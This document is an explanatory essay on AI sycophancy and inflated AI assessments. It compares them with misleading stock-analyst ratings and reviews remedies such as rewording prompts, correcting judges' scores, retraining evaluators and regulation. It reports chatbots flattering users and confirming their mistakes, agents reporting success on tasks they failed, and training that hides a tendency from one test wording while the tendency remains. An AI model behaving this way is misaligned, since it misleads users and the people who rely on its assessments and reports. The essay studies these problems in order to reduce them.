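Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau directly urged people to be sceptical in two image-classification experiments, in which the AI's advice got worse as the task went on. According to TRR 318, the German research centre where they work, this didn't improve people's performance and tended to worsen it.

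These experiments tested errors rather than inflation, so the students had no constant bias to subtract. A student who knows only that half of the answers are wrong can't tell which half. If she becomes more suspicious of all of them, she will reject correct answers along with wrong ones. To benefit from the warning, she has to check individual answers, which takes skill.

Other training may provide some of that skill. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that AI literacy training improved how students managed their use of a language model in a science task. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, taught people about AI and how to write better prompts. Afterwards, the AI was less likely to copy users' incorrect rankings back to them, but their mistakes still got into its answers, which lowered the quality of both its advice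 and their final work. The lesson's benefit came from better advice from the AI, so it isn't evidence that people learned to discount bad advice.

A disclaimer might even increase trust if people take it as a sign of honesty. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, asked 52 people to rate short texts on finance, medicine and AI, some with a disclaimer. In their written comments, some participants treated the AI disclaimer as evidence that the system was honest or aware of its limits. One said this increased their confidence in the information.

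This is weak evidence that disclaimers backfire. It comes from comments in a small exploratory study by a high school student, and the ratings don't establish that disclaimers raised trust. Participants' reports of what influenced them are also unreliable, because they rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.12 out of 5 on average even when there was no disclaimer. In the much larger experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, warnings about sycophancy lowered trust on average.

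Some people may nevertheless react this way. Loewenstein and colleagues mention the same response to human advisers, whose disclosures can make them seem honest, or whose outside payments can look like a sign of professional standing. Others may recognise the bias and not mind it. Chandra and colleagues cite several studies in which some users became sceptical once they noticed a chatbot's sycophancy, while others accepted or even welcomed it. One user described the chatbot as "manipulating you, just not in a bad way".

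### Why might a warning fail?

People may already have allowed for the bias. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users correct for the amount of sycophancy they are used to, and such users would learn nothing new from a banner. But the warnings did lower trust in the chatbot, so some people must have learned something from them. The chatbot in that experiment also had instructions to always take the user's side, which is probably more sycophancy than most users expect.

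A second possibility is that people don't know how much to discount the chatbot's approval. The banner warned that the chatbot "may" agree with users who are wrong, without saying how often. Suppose a woman thinks it equally likely that she was right or wrong in a quarrel, and that the chatbot sides with everyone who is right. If she takes "may" to mean that it also sides with half of the people who are wrong, its approval should make her 67% sure that she was right. If she knows that it sides with everyone, she should stay at 50%. So if it does side with everyone but she doesn't know that, she could believe the banner, reason correctly and still end up too confident.

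None of these experiments tested this explanation by varying only the warning's precision. Researchers could tell one group that the chatbot may agree with them when they are wrong, and another that it has instructions to take every user's side. If the second warning works much better, the problem is a lack of information. Precise information may still not be enough in ordinary use, where the bias varies. Chandra and colleagues' chatbot still misled some simulated users who knew how it chose its replies.

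People may also fail to move far enough away from a number they have just seen, even if they know it is unreliable. Psychologists call this anchoring and have tested it extensively outside AI. In one experiment that Cain describes, 112 students estimated quantities such as the population of the United States after seeing a figure 50% above or below the true one. Some read that the figure came from someone who wanted them to answer too high or too low. Others read that it was random, or that its source might be trying to influence them. The figures strongly affected the students' answers, and the type of warning made no significant difference. However, with about 14 students for each combination of figure and warning, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference between the warnings.

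Anchoring could explain why people correct too little for an AI's score of 7 out of 10. It fits the experiment on quarrels less well, because the chatbot there gave support and reasons rather than a number.

Flattery may also work on people who recognise it. Ibrahim and colleagues cite Chan and Sengupta's *Insincere flattery actually works* (2010), which found that flattery continued to influence people's behaviour even when they knew it was insincere. The labelling experiment partly fits this idea, because the warnings lowered trust but didn't significantly reduce how far people felt that the chatbot understood, validated and cared for them. If those feelings are what sway people, a warning about accuracy wouldn't address the cause. The experiment didn't test whether they are, and the political experiments by Rathje and colleagues suggest otherwise, because the chatbot's facts affected people's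 opinions more than its praise did.

Finally, people may accept that a bias exists but think it affects only others. Psychologists call this the third-person effect. Cain cites research in which many patients agreed that gifts from drug companies could influence doctors in general, but few could imagine the gifts influencing their own doctor. Chatbot users might likewise read a warning banner, agree that the chatbot flatters people and conclude that it is right in their own case. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest this as one reason general warnings fail, but they didn't test it. Researchers could do so by asking people after the conversation how much the chatbot had swayed them and how much it would sway an average user, then checking whether those who see the largest difference respond least to the warning.

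## Who fails to correct, and who bears the loss?

Most experiments on flattering AI report averages, which can look reassuring even when a minority of users lose a lot. Suppose 100 people ask a chatbot to rate café plans that each deserve a 5, and it gives each a 7. Eighty people subtract the correct 2 points and twenty subtract nothing, so on average they remove 80% of the inflation and estimate 5.4. If people open a café only when their estimate is at least 6, the average falls below that threshold. But the twenty who subtracted nothing open theirs, and if each loses $30,000, they bear the entire $600,000 loss.

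Even if users adjust for sycophancy on average, as Conlon and Schwardmann suggest, some of them may still lose heavily. Suppose an AI inflates its ratings by 2 points, and out of a hundred users, sixty subtract 2, twenty subtract nothing, and twenty subtract 4. The average correction is exactly right, but the users who subtract nothing still open bad cafés, and those who subtract 4 will turn down good ones, because they read a 9 for a plan worth 7 as a 5.

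### Losses from misleading stock reports

De Franco and colleagues estimated how much individuals and institutions lost in 50 cases of misleading stock research. The cases come from the Global Research Analyst Settlement, an agreement between American regulators and Wall Street banks first announced in December 2002. Regulators alleged that analysts had made exaggerated or unwarranted claims in 34 of the cases and had committed fraud in four, by recommending shares they privately thought were bad. Much of the evidence came from the analysts' own emails, so it is clearer than usual whether they believed what they published.

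The settlement gave start and end dates for each case, and about half of the periods lasted three months. The shares fell by an average of 32% over these periods. De Franco and colleagues attributed trades of fewer than 1,000 shares to individuals and trades of more than 10,000 shares to institutions. For each group, they then calculated

gain = sum over all days of (shares bought − shares sold) × (final price − price that day),

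where "bought" and "sold" refer to trades that the buyer or the seller initiated. If small traders bought 1,000 more shares than they sold on a day when the price was $40, and the price ended at $25, that day's trading cost them $15,000.

By this measure, small traders lost $2.2 billion and large traders lost $845 million, even though large traders did more of the trading. Institutions' official filings, which don't depend on trade size, also suggest that institutions sold shares. Their average stake in these companies fell by 4.8 percentage points, from 41%, while their stakes in similar companies didn't change significantly. Short selling, a bet that a price will fall, also increased.

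The $2.2 billion is only a rough guide to the harm the reports did. Small traders had been buying these shares at a similar rate in the three months before the misleading periods began, so they might have bought many of them anyway. But the figure leaves out people who already owned the shares and kept them because of the reports. It also doesn't show that large traders gained what small traders lost. Both groups lost money, and the calculation leaves out medium-sized trades and the side of each trade that didn't initiate it. Regulators probably chose extreme cases, mostly technology companies whose shares were collapsing.

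Institutions may have done better because they had better information, not because they were better at discounting inflated ratings. In 16 of the cases, analysts had privately given institutions a negative opinion. One analyst at Lehman Brothers rated every share he covered "strong buy" but told an institutional investor, "if it's in my group it's a short", meaning a share to bet against. In these cases, institutions' average stake fell by 10.7 percentage points, more than twice the fall in the full sample. But the gap between small and large traders' losses was no wider than in the full sample, so private tips are probably not the whole explanation.

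Hirshleifer, Shi and Wu (2022), in *Do Sell-Side Analysts Say “Buy” While Whispering “Sell”?*, found signs of the same practice in China, where fund managers vote in a contest for star analysts. Managers were more likely to vote for analysts who publicly recommended shares those managers were selling. In the paper's model, an analyst gives the same favourable rating to strong companies and to somewhat weaker ones, then privately tells a connected fund which is which. A small investor who knows all about this practice still can't tell the companies apart.

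Access can matter with AI too, because a company that builds a product on a language model knows what instructions it gave the model, and the product's users often don't.

### How naive customers can subsidise sophisticated ones

Sophisticated customers sometimes benefit from a practice that misleads others, so they have little reason to help end it. *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2006) explains this with the example of a hotel. A room costs the hotel $100 to provide and, for simplicity, extras such as parking and room service cost it nothing. Naive guests don't think about the extras when they book and end up spending $20 on them. Sophisticated guests avoid them by planning ahead, which causes them inconvenience worth $10.

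Suppose three-quarters of guests are naive. The hotel then earns an average of $15 per guest from extras, and competition forces it to pass this on by charging only $85 for the room. An honest rival includes the extras and charges $100.

| Guest | Room | Extras | Inconvenience | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive guest at the first hotel | $85 | $20 | $0 | $105 |
| Sophisticated guest at the first hotel | $85 | $0 | $10 | $95 |
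| Any guest at the honest hotel | $100 | $0 | $0 | $100 |

The honest hotel would gain no customers by advertising that its competitor's extras are expensive. A naive guest who learned this would become a sophisticated one, and her cheapest option would be to stay at the competitor and avoid the extras. The competitor would lose money if it educated guests itself. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing", and it holds even if advertising is free and many hotels compete.

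In this example, hotels can keep hiding the price of extras as long as more than half of guests are naive. The threshold is the cost of avoiding the extras divided by their price, here $10/$20. If fewer guests are naive, hotels can do better by openly charging $10 for extras and $90 for the room. Guests can also learn from experience, which makes hiding the price harder to sustain. But Gabaix and Laibson point out that new customers keep arriving, old ones forget, and firms invent new charges.

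A flattering chatbot fits this model only if naive users bring in extra money, for example by keeping their subscriptions longer, and that money makes the product cheaper or better for everyone. An informed user could then stay with the flattering chatbot, ask it for objections to her plan and discount its praise. Like the honest hotel, a rival that advertised its honesty would struggle to win her over.

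A user has more reason to switch chatbots if discounting can't recover the information she needs. If a flattering chatbot gives a 10 to every plan worth 8 or more, she can't work out which of these plans is best by discounting its scores, but an honest rival's scores can show her. Competition should therefore work better against inflation that destroys information than against a constant upward shift, if users know that the information is missing.

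### When do sceptics protect everyone else?

Armstrong's *Search and Ripoff Externalities* (2015) distinguishes markets like the hotel's, where naive customers subsidise the others, from markets where informed customers protect the naive ones. Suppose two shops sell an item that costs nothing to make and is worth $100 to every buyer. Some buyers compare the two prices, and the rest pick a shop at random. If nobody compares, both shops charge $100. If at least some buyers compare, Armstrong's formulas give the following average prices.

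| Share of buyers who compare prices | Average price they pay | Average price the others pay |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $87 | $90 |
| 50% | $45 | $55 |
| 90% | $9 | $16 |

Buyers who don't compare prices benefit from those who do, because a shop has to offer everyone the same price. If nine in ten buyers compare, a shop that charges $100 will lose most of its customers. But with more shops, buyers who compare pay less on average while the others pay more, because each shop has a smaller chance of winning the buyers who compare and concentrates on those who don't.

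Share prices can protect naive investors in a similar way. Suppose a share is worth $50, but an inflated rating leads small investors to think it is worth $70. If informed traders sell until the price falls to $52, a small investor who then buys it overpays by $2 instead of $20, even if she doesn't know the rating was inflated. But the informed traders profit by selling to other small investors while the price is still too high. In the cases De Franco and colleagues studied, the price clearly didn't adjust in time to protect every buyer.

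In Armstrong's third kind of market, the two groups don't affect each other. His example is a lucky charm for predicting lottery numbers, which gullible people buy and others ignore. A private conversation with a chatbot is closest to this case. If one user reads her 7 as a 5, her correction doesn't lower a price for anyone else, and the next user receives the same inflated 7. In theory, scepticism can even harm naive users if the evaluator responds by exaggerating more.

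Users share the same model, though, so public complaints can protect people who haven't noticed a problem. When OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025, everyone who used that model benefited. But complaints are more likely when the flattery is absurd, as with the joke business idea on Reddit. Few people will complain about a café plan that got a 7 instead of a 5, because they can't tell that the score was wrong.

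Naive users can also affect sceptical users of the same model. If a developer trains the next version on thumbs-up clicks, approval from users who enjoy the flattery will influence the answers everyone gets.

Reviews may offer little protection, because people don't necessarily give more accurate chatbots better ratings. On a five-point scale for respect, Naveed and Fain's participants rated the accuracy-first version about 0.7 to 0.8 points lower than the other versions.

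The evidence on switching is mixed. Ibrahim and colleagues found that most people who could choose picked a sycophantic AI over more balanced ones for discussing personal matters. They chose it because the conversation was easy and made them feel understood, not because they thought its advice was better. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants were slightly less willing to use the more sycophantic chatbot again than the ordinary one. About 65% overall wanted to keep the same chatbot, and the difference between the two chatbots was 1.5 percentage points, which was only marginally significant. This suggests that users may resist an increase in flattery, but not strongly enough to put much pressure on a developer.

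Participants in the same experiment also didn't seek AI advice more often for the decisions where it was least helpful. They were more likely to want a chat when a question had a correct answer or was complex, and less likely when it was a moral question. If anything, the chats narrowed the gap between opposite sides more in the decisions where people wanted to chat. Choosing when to consult a chatbot may therefore protect some users a little, even if they can't discount what it tells them.

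### Which AI users are misled?

People new to a subject have the most to lose from a chatbot that agrees with their mistakes. Bo and colleagues measured this loss by asking 24 undergraduates new to machine learning to fix two programs, each with four planted errors. The students had 10 to 15 minutes per program and used the sycophantic chatbot for one and the corrective chatbot for the other.

Students achieved an average of 49% of the possible improvement with the corrective chatbot and 5% with the sycophantic one, and the 5% is statistically indistinguishable from no improvement. Students asked the two chatbots similar proportions of misguided questions and relied on their advice about equally often. But the sycophantic chatbot confirmed mistaken ideas more often, and some students then spent much of their time trying to make an irrelevant fix work.

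The gap may be smaller with ordinary chatbots. A separate language model, which had the solutions, identified each student's misconceptions and passed them on to both chatbots. This gave the corrective chatbot an unusual advantage, while the sycophantic one was instructed to go along with the mistakes. The experiment had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether the sycophantic chatbot was worse than no help at all.

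Afterwards, only seven of the 24 students described a difference related to sycophancy. Five others noticed something else, such as the tone or formatting, and twelve noticed no difference, so 71% missed the sycophancy. On average, students rated the chatbots about equally helpful and reliable, but felt they had improved the program more with the corrective one.

Some students blamed themselves for the difference. One thought they had done worse with the sycophantic chatbot because they had asked it uninformed questions. A user who explains bad results this way won't learn from them to discount the chatbot's advice.

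Even so, students who used AI heavily in everyday life seemed less affected by sycophancy. Bo and colleagues scored how accurate and confident students' beliefs about the program were, on a scale from −100 to 100. Sycophancy lowered this score by about 22 points among light users of AI but only about 4 among heavy users. Yet heavy users were no more likely to notice the sycophancy, and neither were students who knew more about machine learning. Heavy users may have had habits, such as asking for alternatives, that helped even though they didn't recognise the bias. With only 24 students, the difference could easily be due to chance.

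Conlon and Schwardmann found a similar pattern in their much larger experiment, where people who used AI at least weekly converged more than those who used it less often. This may reflect skill at discounting or greater trust in AI. People who benefit from AI advice are also more likely to keep using it, so their skill may have come before their experience.

The result is also not fully consistent, because people who used AI for personal decisions or for work did not converge significantly more than others. A better test would randomly assign infrequent users to several weeks of regular use and check whether they became better at discounting.

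Cheng and colleagues found little evidence that experience protects people in personal conflicts. After correcting for multiple comparisons, they found that only attitudes towards AI clearly changed the effect of sycophancy, while age and previous AI use did not. The chatbot's approval made people feel more in the right, especially if they viewed AI favourably. If frequent users tend to like AI more, their greater readiness to believe it may offset any skill they gain from experience.

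Knowledge of the subject seems more useful than familiarity with chatbots, at least when users can check the answer. In *Not Everyone Wins with LLMs* (2025), technical experience best predicted how well data-science students did on their homework with AI help. Experienced students gave the AI clearer context and divided problems into parts, while novices tended to turn to it when they got stuck. Demonstrations and extra time helped students write clearer prompts, but the students still found it hard to evaluate the answers. The experienced students would probably have done better without AI too, so this doesn't show that they discounted flattery.

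Judging an answer is also hard because a fluent explanation can make it more convincing without making it more accurate. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment by Steyvers and colleagues in which 301 people saw AI answers with explanations of different lengths. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The same paper stresses that AI can make people underestimate as well as overestimate themselves, so unskilled users are not necessarily too confident.

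General knowledge about AI may mainly help people make use of a warning. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) tested structured information about the risks of using chatbots for health questions. After reading this information, people who knew more about AI became more confident in their decisions. Those who knew less lost more trust in the chatbot but didn't become more confident in their decisions.

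### People who never saw the conversation

An inflated assessment can also harm people who had no chance to discount it. Cheng and colleagues' participants were less willing to make amends after a chatbot's approval than after its disapproval, and a friend or partner who doesn't get an apology bears part of the loss. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that harm may also develop more slowly, as people get used to effortless understanding from AI and come to expect more from the people close to them.

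Such people can also miss out on compensation, as some did in the stock analyst settlement. The banks agreed to pay investors $432.75 million, about a fifth of what small traders had lost by De Franco and colleagues' estimate. Only clients of those banks were eligible, but the research had also reached other investors through television, news services and other brokers. Credit Suisse First Boston, for example, supplied its research to Edward Jones, which had more offices than any other broker in the United States and was not part of the settlement. Edward Jones customers who bought shares because of that research could not claim any of the money.

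AI assessments can spread in the same way. A student whose chatbot calls a weak draft excellent may hand it in without revising, which leaves the teacher to find the faults. The harm isn't certain, since Naveed and Fain found no significant loss of quality in their email experiment. An employer who accepts software because an AI judge approved it takes a bigger risk. In the tests of AI judges on computer tasks, only about 58% of the runs that one lenient judge accepted had succeeded.

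Applicants can also choose which assessments a bank or investor sees. A café owner can ask a chatbot about her plan five times, or ask five chatbots, and include only the highest score in her loan application. The bank can't see how many assessments she collected, just as a buyer of mortgage bonds can't see how many rating opinions the issuer collected.

Suppose a bank receives 100 applications, each with an AI score of 7. Half of the owners used a flattering chatbot, and their plans deserve a 5. The other half asked for a frank assessment, and their plans deserve the 7. The bank knows the scores are 1 point too high on average, so it subtracts 1 from each and treats every plan as a 6. If it lends to plans worth at least 6, it will fund 50 plans that it should have turned down. If it requires a 6.5, it will reject all 100 plans, including the 50 whose scores were accurate.

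## What protects people better than their own correction?

A bank that receives scores from both flattering and frank chatbots can't correct them by subtracting a point from each. It could instead score every café plan itself with one AI system, using the same wording each time and not saying whose plan it is. Other remedies also act on the assessment itself, before anyone has to discount it.

| Remedy | Who does the correcting | What they need | Does it protect naive users? |
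|---|---|---|---|
| Asking differently | The user, or a developer who builds it in | To know that wording matters | Only if a developer builds it in |
| Correcting the score | The developer, or an organisation with many cases | Similar cases of known quality | Yes, if they see only the corrected score |
| Changing the evaluator | The developer | Examples of its errors, and a willingness to risk lower user ratings | Yes |
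| Changing the institution | A regulator, or the company itself | Power over how evaluators work and what they publish | Yes, if the bias falls; less so if they have to interpret published figures |

### Asking the question differently

A user can ask a question instead of stating an opinion. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) rewrote each of 40 debatable yes-or-no questions, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds, as statements of varying confidence. They gave the questions and the statements to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. AI graders found almost no sycophancy in the answers to questions. Sycophancy scores for the answers to statements were 24 percentage points higher, and were highest when the user claimed to be convinced.

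The researchers, most of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, also tested ways to reduce sycophancy when a user makes a statement. Telling the model not to be sycophantic helped. Having it turn the statement into a question before answering helped about one and a half times as much. The best method, nearly three times as effective as the instruction, was to have a second model rewrite the statement, so that the answering model received only the question. Part of this improvement follows by definition, since a question contains no opinion to agree with, and the test doesn't show that the answers became more accurate.

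How the user asks also matters. Parikh asked models about pairs of defensible options, such as the cat names Luna and Willow, and tested both options in each pair. On average, the models approved of an option 71% of the time when the user asked "Should I go with Luna?" but 48% of the time when she asked whether Luna was the better choice. If the question also named Willow, approval fell to 31%, though some of those answers may have been refusals to choose. Adding "I've settled on Luna" before asking whether it was the better choice raised agreement by 24 points on average and increased it in 105 of the 106 models. So a neutral question does little to protect the user if she has already revealed her preference.

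Asking a model for the opposing case can work well if the request is thorough. *SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) gave six models contested yes-or-no questions along with a hint of the answer the user expected. Claude Opus 4.6 was about 25 times as likely to say yes after a strong hint at yes as after a strong hint at no. The hint made almost no difference when a prompt had the model work out what it would say after the opposite hint, and after no hint, before giving its final answer.

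A plain instruction not to be sycophantic was less reliable, and it made some models more sycophantic. But the special prompt made Claude Haiku 4.5, which already tended to contradict the user, do so even more. The prompt also contained ten worked examples, which few café owners would bother to write.

People in difficult situations may benefit least from careful wording. In *SyPS*, Huang, Fu and Ren (2026) tested nine models with downloadable weights and found that asking for an independent judgement tended to reduce sycophancy, while seeking reassurance or expressing distress often increased it. When users asked for open-ended advice about personal dilemmas, some models stayed highly sycophantic under most wordings.

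Hiding who wrote a piece of work removes another cue. In Naveed and Fain's feedback tests, the model was usually more positive when the user said the work was hers, so she can avoid this by not saying so. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) left answers unchanged but labelled them as, for example, written by GPT-4 or the much weaker GPT-2, or found helpful by 92% of reviewers. Unfavourable labels lowered AI judges' scores more than favourable ones raised them. Hiding such information may therefore do more to prevent undeserved low scores than to prevent inflation.

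All these techniques require users to know that they need them. A café owner who believes the 7 her plan received has no reason to ask for the case against it. Dubois and colleagues point out that developers could add the rewriting step to the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before every conversation. This would also protect users who don't know they need it.

### Asking for a ranking instead of a score

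A ranking can't be too high on average, so it might seem to avoid inflation altogether. Huang and Zhou's *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) tested this on 232 ICLR conference submissions, mostly using GPT-4o-mini, a small older model. When the model scored each paper separately from 1 to 10, its scores averaged 2.13 points above the human reviewers'. It gave a failing score to only 4.3% of the papers the reviewers placed below the pass mark.

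The researchers then had the model compare papers in pairs and converted the wins and losses into scores from 1 to 10. The inflation fell to 0.67 points, and the model failed 66.4% of the papers below the pass mark.

Much of this improvement came from the conversion, which gives the lowest-ranked paper a 1 and the highest-ranked a 10 however good they are. The pairwise comparisons didn't rank the papers better, since both methods had a rank correlation of about 0.4 with the human scores. With another model, GPT-oss-120B, the pairwise method produced slightly more inflation than separate scoring. A ranking also can't show whether the best plan in a group is good, and a café owner with one plan has nothing to rank it against.

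Side-by-side comparisons are more useful for breaking ties. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), an AI judge could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 values, so 67% of pairs of answers tied. When the researchers asked GPT-5 to compare the answers directly, it nearly always chose one, and its choices recovered real differences that the separate scores had missed.

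However, a judge that has to choose may pick a winner even when it would give the answers nearly equal scores. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini's scores for competing answers differed by only 0.19 points out of 10 on average. The model still picked winners when asked to compare them, and its choice often changed when the researchers repeated the question. Users should therefore ask for a comparison several times before relying on it.

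### Correcting the score before anyone sees it

An organisation with many cases can correct an AI's scores itself, most simply by moving the pass mark. Huang and Zhou also had GPT-4o-mini score all 11,513 ICLR papers from that year that had human scores. Human reviewers had scored 59.5% of them below the pass mark of 6, but the model failed only 0.5% of those papers. They then raised the model's pass mark until it also failed 59.5% of all papers.

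This adjustment raised the model's agreement with the human verdicts from 0.004 to 0.112, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Pairwise comparison reached only 0.079 after the same adjustment and needed about four times as many calls to the model. For this model, correcting inflated scores worked better than replacing them with a ranking. Neither method was good enough to use alone, because rejecting every paper would have been right more often. The adjustment also requires knowing roughly what share of papers should fail.

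For AI judges that only say whether an answer is right or wrong, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that epidemiologists have long used for imperfect medical tests. It needs two facts about the judge. Sensitivity is the share of successes it accepts, and specificity is the share of failures it catches. The formula is

true success rate = (approval rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

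Suppose a developer runs a coding agent on 1,000 tasks and an AI judge approves 600 of them. To measure the judge's errors, people check 200 other tasks, of which 100 turn out to be successes and 100 failures. The judge had accepted 90 of the successes and caught 70 of the failures, so its sensitivity is 0.9 and its specificity 0.7. The corrected success rate is

(0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 50%.

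The agent therefore succeeded on about half the tasks, not 60%. If it succeeded on 500 of 1,000 tasks, a judge with these error rates would approve 450 of the successes and 150 of the failures, for a total of 600, or 60%.

The correction doesn't show which 150 approvals were wrong, so a customer who receives one approved piece of software knows only that it has a 75% chance of working.

Small samples also leave a lot of uncertainty. In this example, Lee and colleagues' method gives a 95% confidence interval of about 40% to 60%. If people had instead checked 200 random tasks from the original 1,000, the interval would have been about 43% to 57%, so the developer would have gotten a more precise estimate without the AI judge.

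A more accurate judge can be worth using. If a judge correctly identified 90% of successes and 90% of failures, and could assess a very large number of tasks, the corrected estimate would be more precise than human checking alone when the true success rate is between about 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on people's preferences between chatbot answers was accurate enough to improve on human checking, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark.

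### When the correction breaks

The formula still works if the agent's success rate changes. Suppose a better agent succeeds on 90% of tasks. The same judge will approve 84%, which is now too low, and the formula corrects this to 90%. A developer who had learned to subtract 10 points would estimate 74%.

The correction fails if the judge's error rates change. Suppose a new agent succeeds half the time, as the first one did, but describes its failures more convincingly, so the judge catches only 50% of them. The judge will approve 70% of the tasks, and the old correction will give a success rate of 67% instead of the true 50%.

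Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case in which correcting an AI judge's verdicts made a comparison between two models much worse. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The raw verdicts of the judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting them with the same error rates for both models put Gemma 33 points behind.

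The judge barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. The formula's denominator, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, was only 0.09 for Gemma, compared with 0.38 for Qwen. Dividing by such a small number turns a slight error into a large one. When Fiedler measured the error rates separately for each model, the result no longer clearly favored the wrong model, but the confidence interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. Another method, which relies more on the human labels when the judge is poor, correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead at 14.9 points.

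Fiedler recommends measuring the AI judge's error rates for each model and drawing weaker conclusions when the judge is poor or its error rates differ between models. This requires more human labels, which reduces the savings from using the judge.

If the organisation does this work properly, readers of the corrected figure don't need to know there was a bias. But a café owner can't collect 200 comparable plans, so only the chatbot's developer or another large organisation could make such a correction for her. Even then, the correction couldn't distinguish between plans that had all received a 10.

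### Making the evaluator less biased

More detailed grading instructions may not be enough. Huang and Zhou's prompt already described what each band of scores meant, yet the model's scores were more than 2 points too high. Showing the model three similar papers with their human scores raised the inflation to 2.51 points, perhaps because the examples covered too narrow a range (none had scored above 8).

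Training has produced clearer improvements. Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small and very lenient model, to judge whether AI agents had completed computer tasks. They used nearly 97,000 examples on which several strong AI judges had agreed, then focused further training on cases where an agent had failed but reported success.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Failed runs caught | 59.9% | 86.0% |
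| Successful runs accepted | 98.9% | 86.6% |
| Failed runs caught, difficult cases only | 14.1% | 57.6% |

With the benchmark's mix of successes and failures, the chance that an accepted run had succeeded rose from about 65% to 82%. But the trained judge also wrongly rejected 13% of successful runs, up from 1%. That trade is good for a developer who would otherwise train new models on failures labelled as successes, but bad if a person has to redo the work after every rejection.

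The trained judge also caught more failures than general-purpose models from the same family on three independent benchmarks. It is cheap enough to use at scale, since 51,200 verdicts would cost about $68, compared with about $4,000 for Claude Opus 4.8. Longer reasoning helped weak judges slightly and the best ones hardly at all. Sun and colleagues suggest that telling a judge to check explicitly whether each task is complete might reduce leniency, but they haven't tested this.

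Developers can also alter a model's internal activity while it is judging. Xu and colleagues found activity patterns associated with biased scores in three models. Shifting the activity in the opposite direction restored the normal scores, whereas random shifts of the same size had far less effect. They tested this method on answers that had scored unfairly low because of a label, so it may work less well on inflated scores. It also requires access to the model's internals, which users of commercial chatbots don't have.

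The main drawback of making chatbots less flattering may be that users like them less. In experiments on personal conflicts, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that participants rated sycophantic answers higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic AI more and were more willing to use it again. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people slightly preferred an ordinary chatbot to a more sycophantic one, but that doesn't mean they would prefer one less flattering than today's chatbots. A developer who makes a chatbot franker may therefore lose users to a competitor.

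Training can also suppress one sign of a model's tendency to agree with users without removing the tendency itself. Parikh found that newer models often resist when a user seeks agreement by asking, "Luna is the better choice, right?" Of the 106 models, 35 agreed significantly less with this wording than with a neutral question. Yet all 35 agreed at least as much as they did with the neutral question when the user said she had settled on Luna. Parikh warns that if developers train against one wording, tests that use it will make the tendency seem to be gone. Testers would need to change the wording for each new release.

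### What the analyst reforms achieved

American regulators tried to change analysts' incentives and what readers knew about those incentives. New rules in 2002 banned firms from tying an analyst's pay to particular banking deals. Every research report also had to state what share of the firm's ratings were "buy", "hold" and "sell", and how many companies in each group were banking clients. In April 2003, ten large banks finalised the Global Research Analyst Settlement, worth about $1.4 billion. It required the banks to separate their research departments from investment banking, stop bankers from influencing analysts' pay, and provide clients with independent research for five years.

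Barber, Lehavy and colleagues (2006) found in *Buys, Holds, and Sells* that "buy" ratings fell from 74% of the total in mid-2000 to 42% in mid-2003, while "sell" ratings rose from 2% to 17%. The decline began two years before the new rules, when technology shares were crashing, so the reforms can explain only part of it. Barber and colleagues think the duty to publish the distribution of ratings probably contributed.

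The published distributions also helped readers interpret individual ratings. Suppose one broker rates 30% of companies "buy" and another rates 80% of the same companies "buy". If both rank the companies correctly, a "buy" from the first broker means that a company is in the top 30%, but a "buy" from the second means only that it isn't in the bottom 20%. A "hold" or "sell" from the second broker, though, is a serious warning. Consistent with this, upgrades to "buy" were more profitable to follow when they came from the brokers with the fewest "buy" ratings, and downgrades when they came from those with the most.

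*Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* (Kadan, Madureira and colleagues, 2009) examined the effects of the reforms. Favourable ratings became rarer and more informative. Affiliated analysts were no longer more likely than others to issue them, although they were still reluctant to issue negative ones. But neutral and negative ratings became more common and less informative, and ratings overall became less informative too. One reason may be that many firms had replaced their five-step scales with three-step ones, which can't distinguish a "strong buy" from a "buy".

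The reforms therefore probably helped small investors who took ratings literally, because the ratings became less inflated. Large investors who already discounted the ratings had less to gain and may have lost some useful information.

### An equivalent for AI evaluators

Publishing the distribution of a chatbot's scores would mean little on its own, because nobody knows how good its users' plans are. A developer or an outside tester would have to give the chatbot a fixed set of plans that several experts had already scored. The tester could then publish the scores the chatbot gives to plans the experts rated 5. The test would have to include questions people really ask, such as "What do you think of my plan?", and the tester would have to repeat it after every update. The plans would have to stay secret so that developers couldn't train on them.

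The chatbot could then tell the café owner that it usually gives a 7 to plans that experts rate 5. This would give her the size of the bias, which the warning labels in the experiment by Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues did not. Whether people would use such a figure is unknown, and it would not help those who ignored it.

Separating the evaluator from the source of its bias is harder with a chatbot than it was with a bank. Banks could put a barrier between analysts and bankers because the flattered company and the investor reading the rating were different customers. But a café owner who asks a chatbot about her own plan is both the person being flattered and the person reading the assessment. A developer could still avoid training on users' thumbs-up clicks on assessments, and could let staff whose pay doesn't depend on usage decide whether a new version is too flattering to release.

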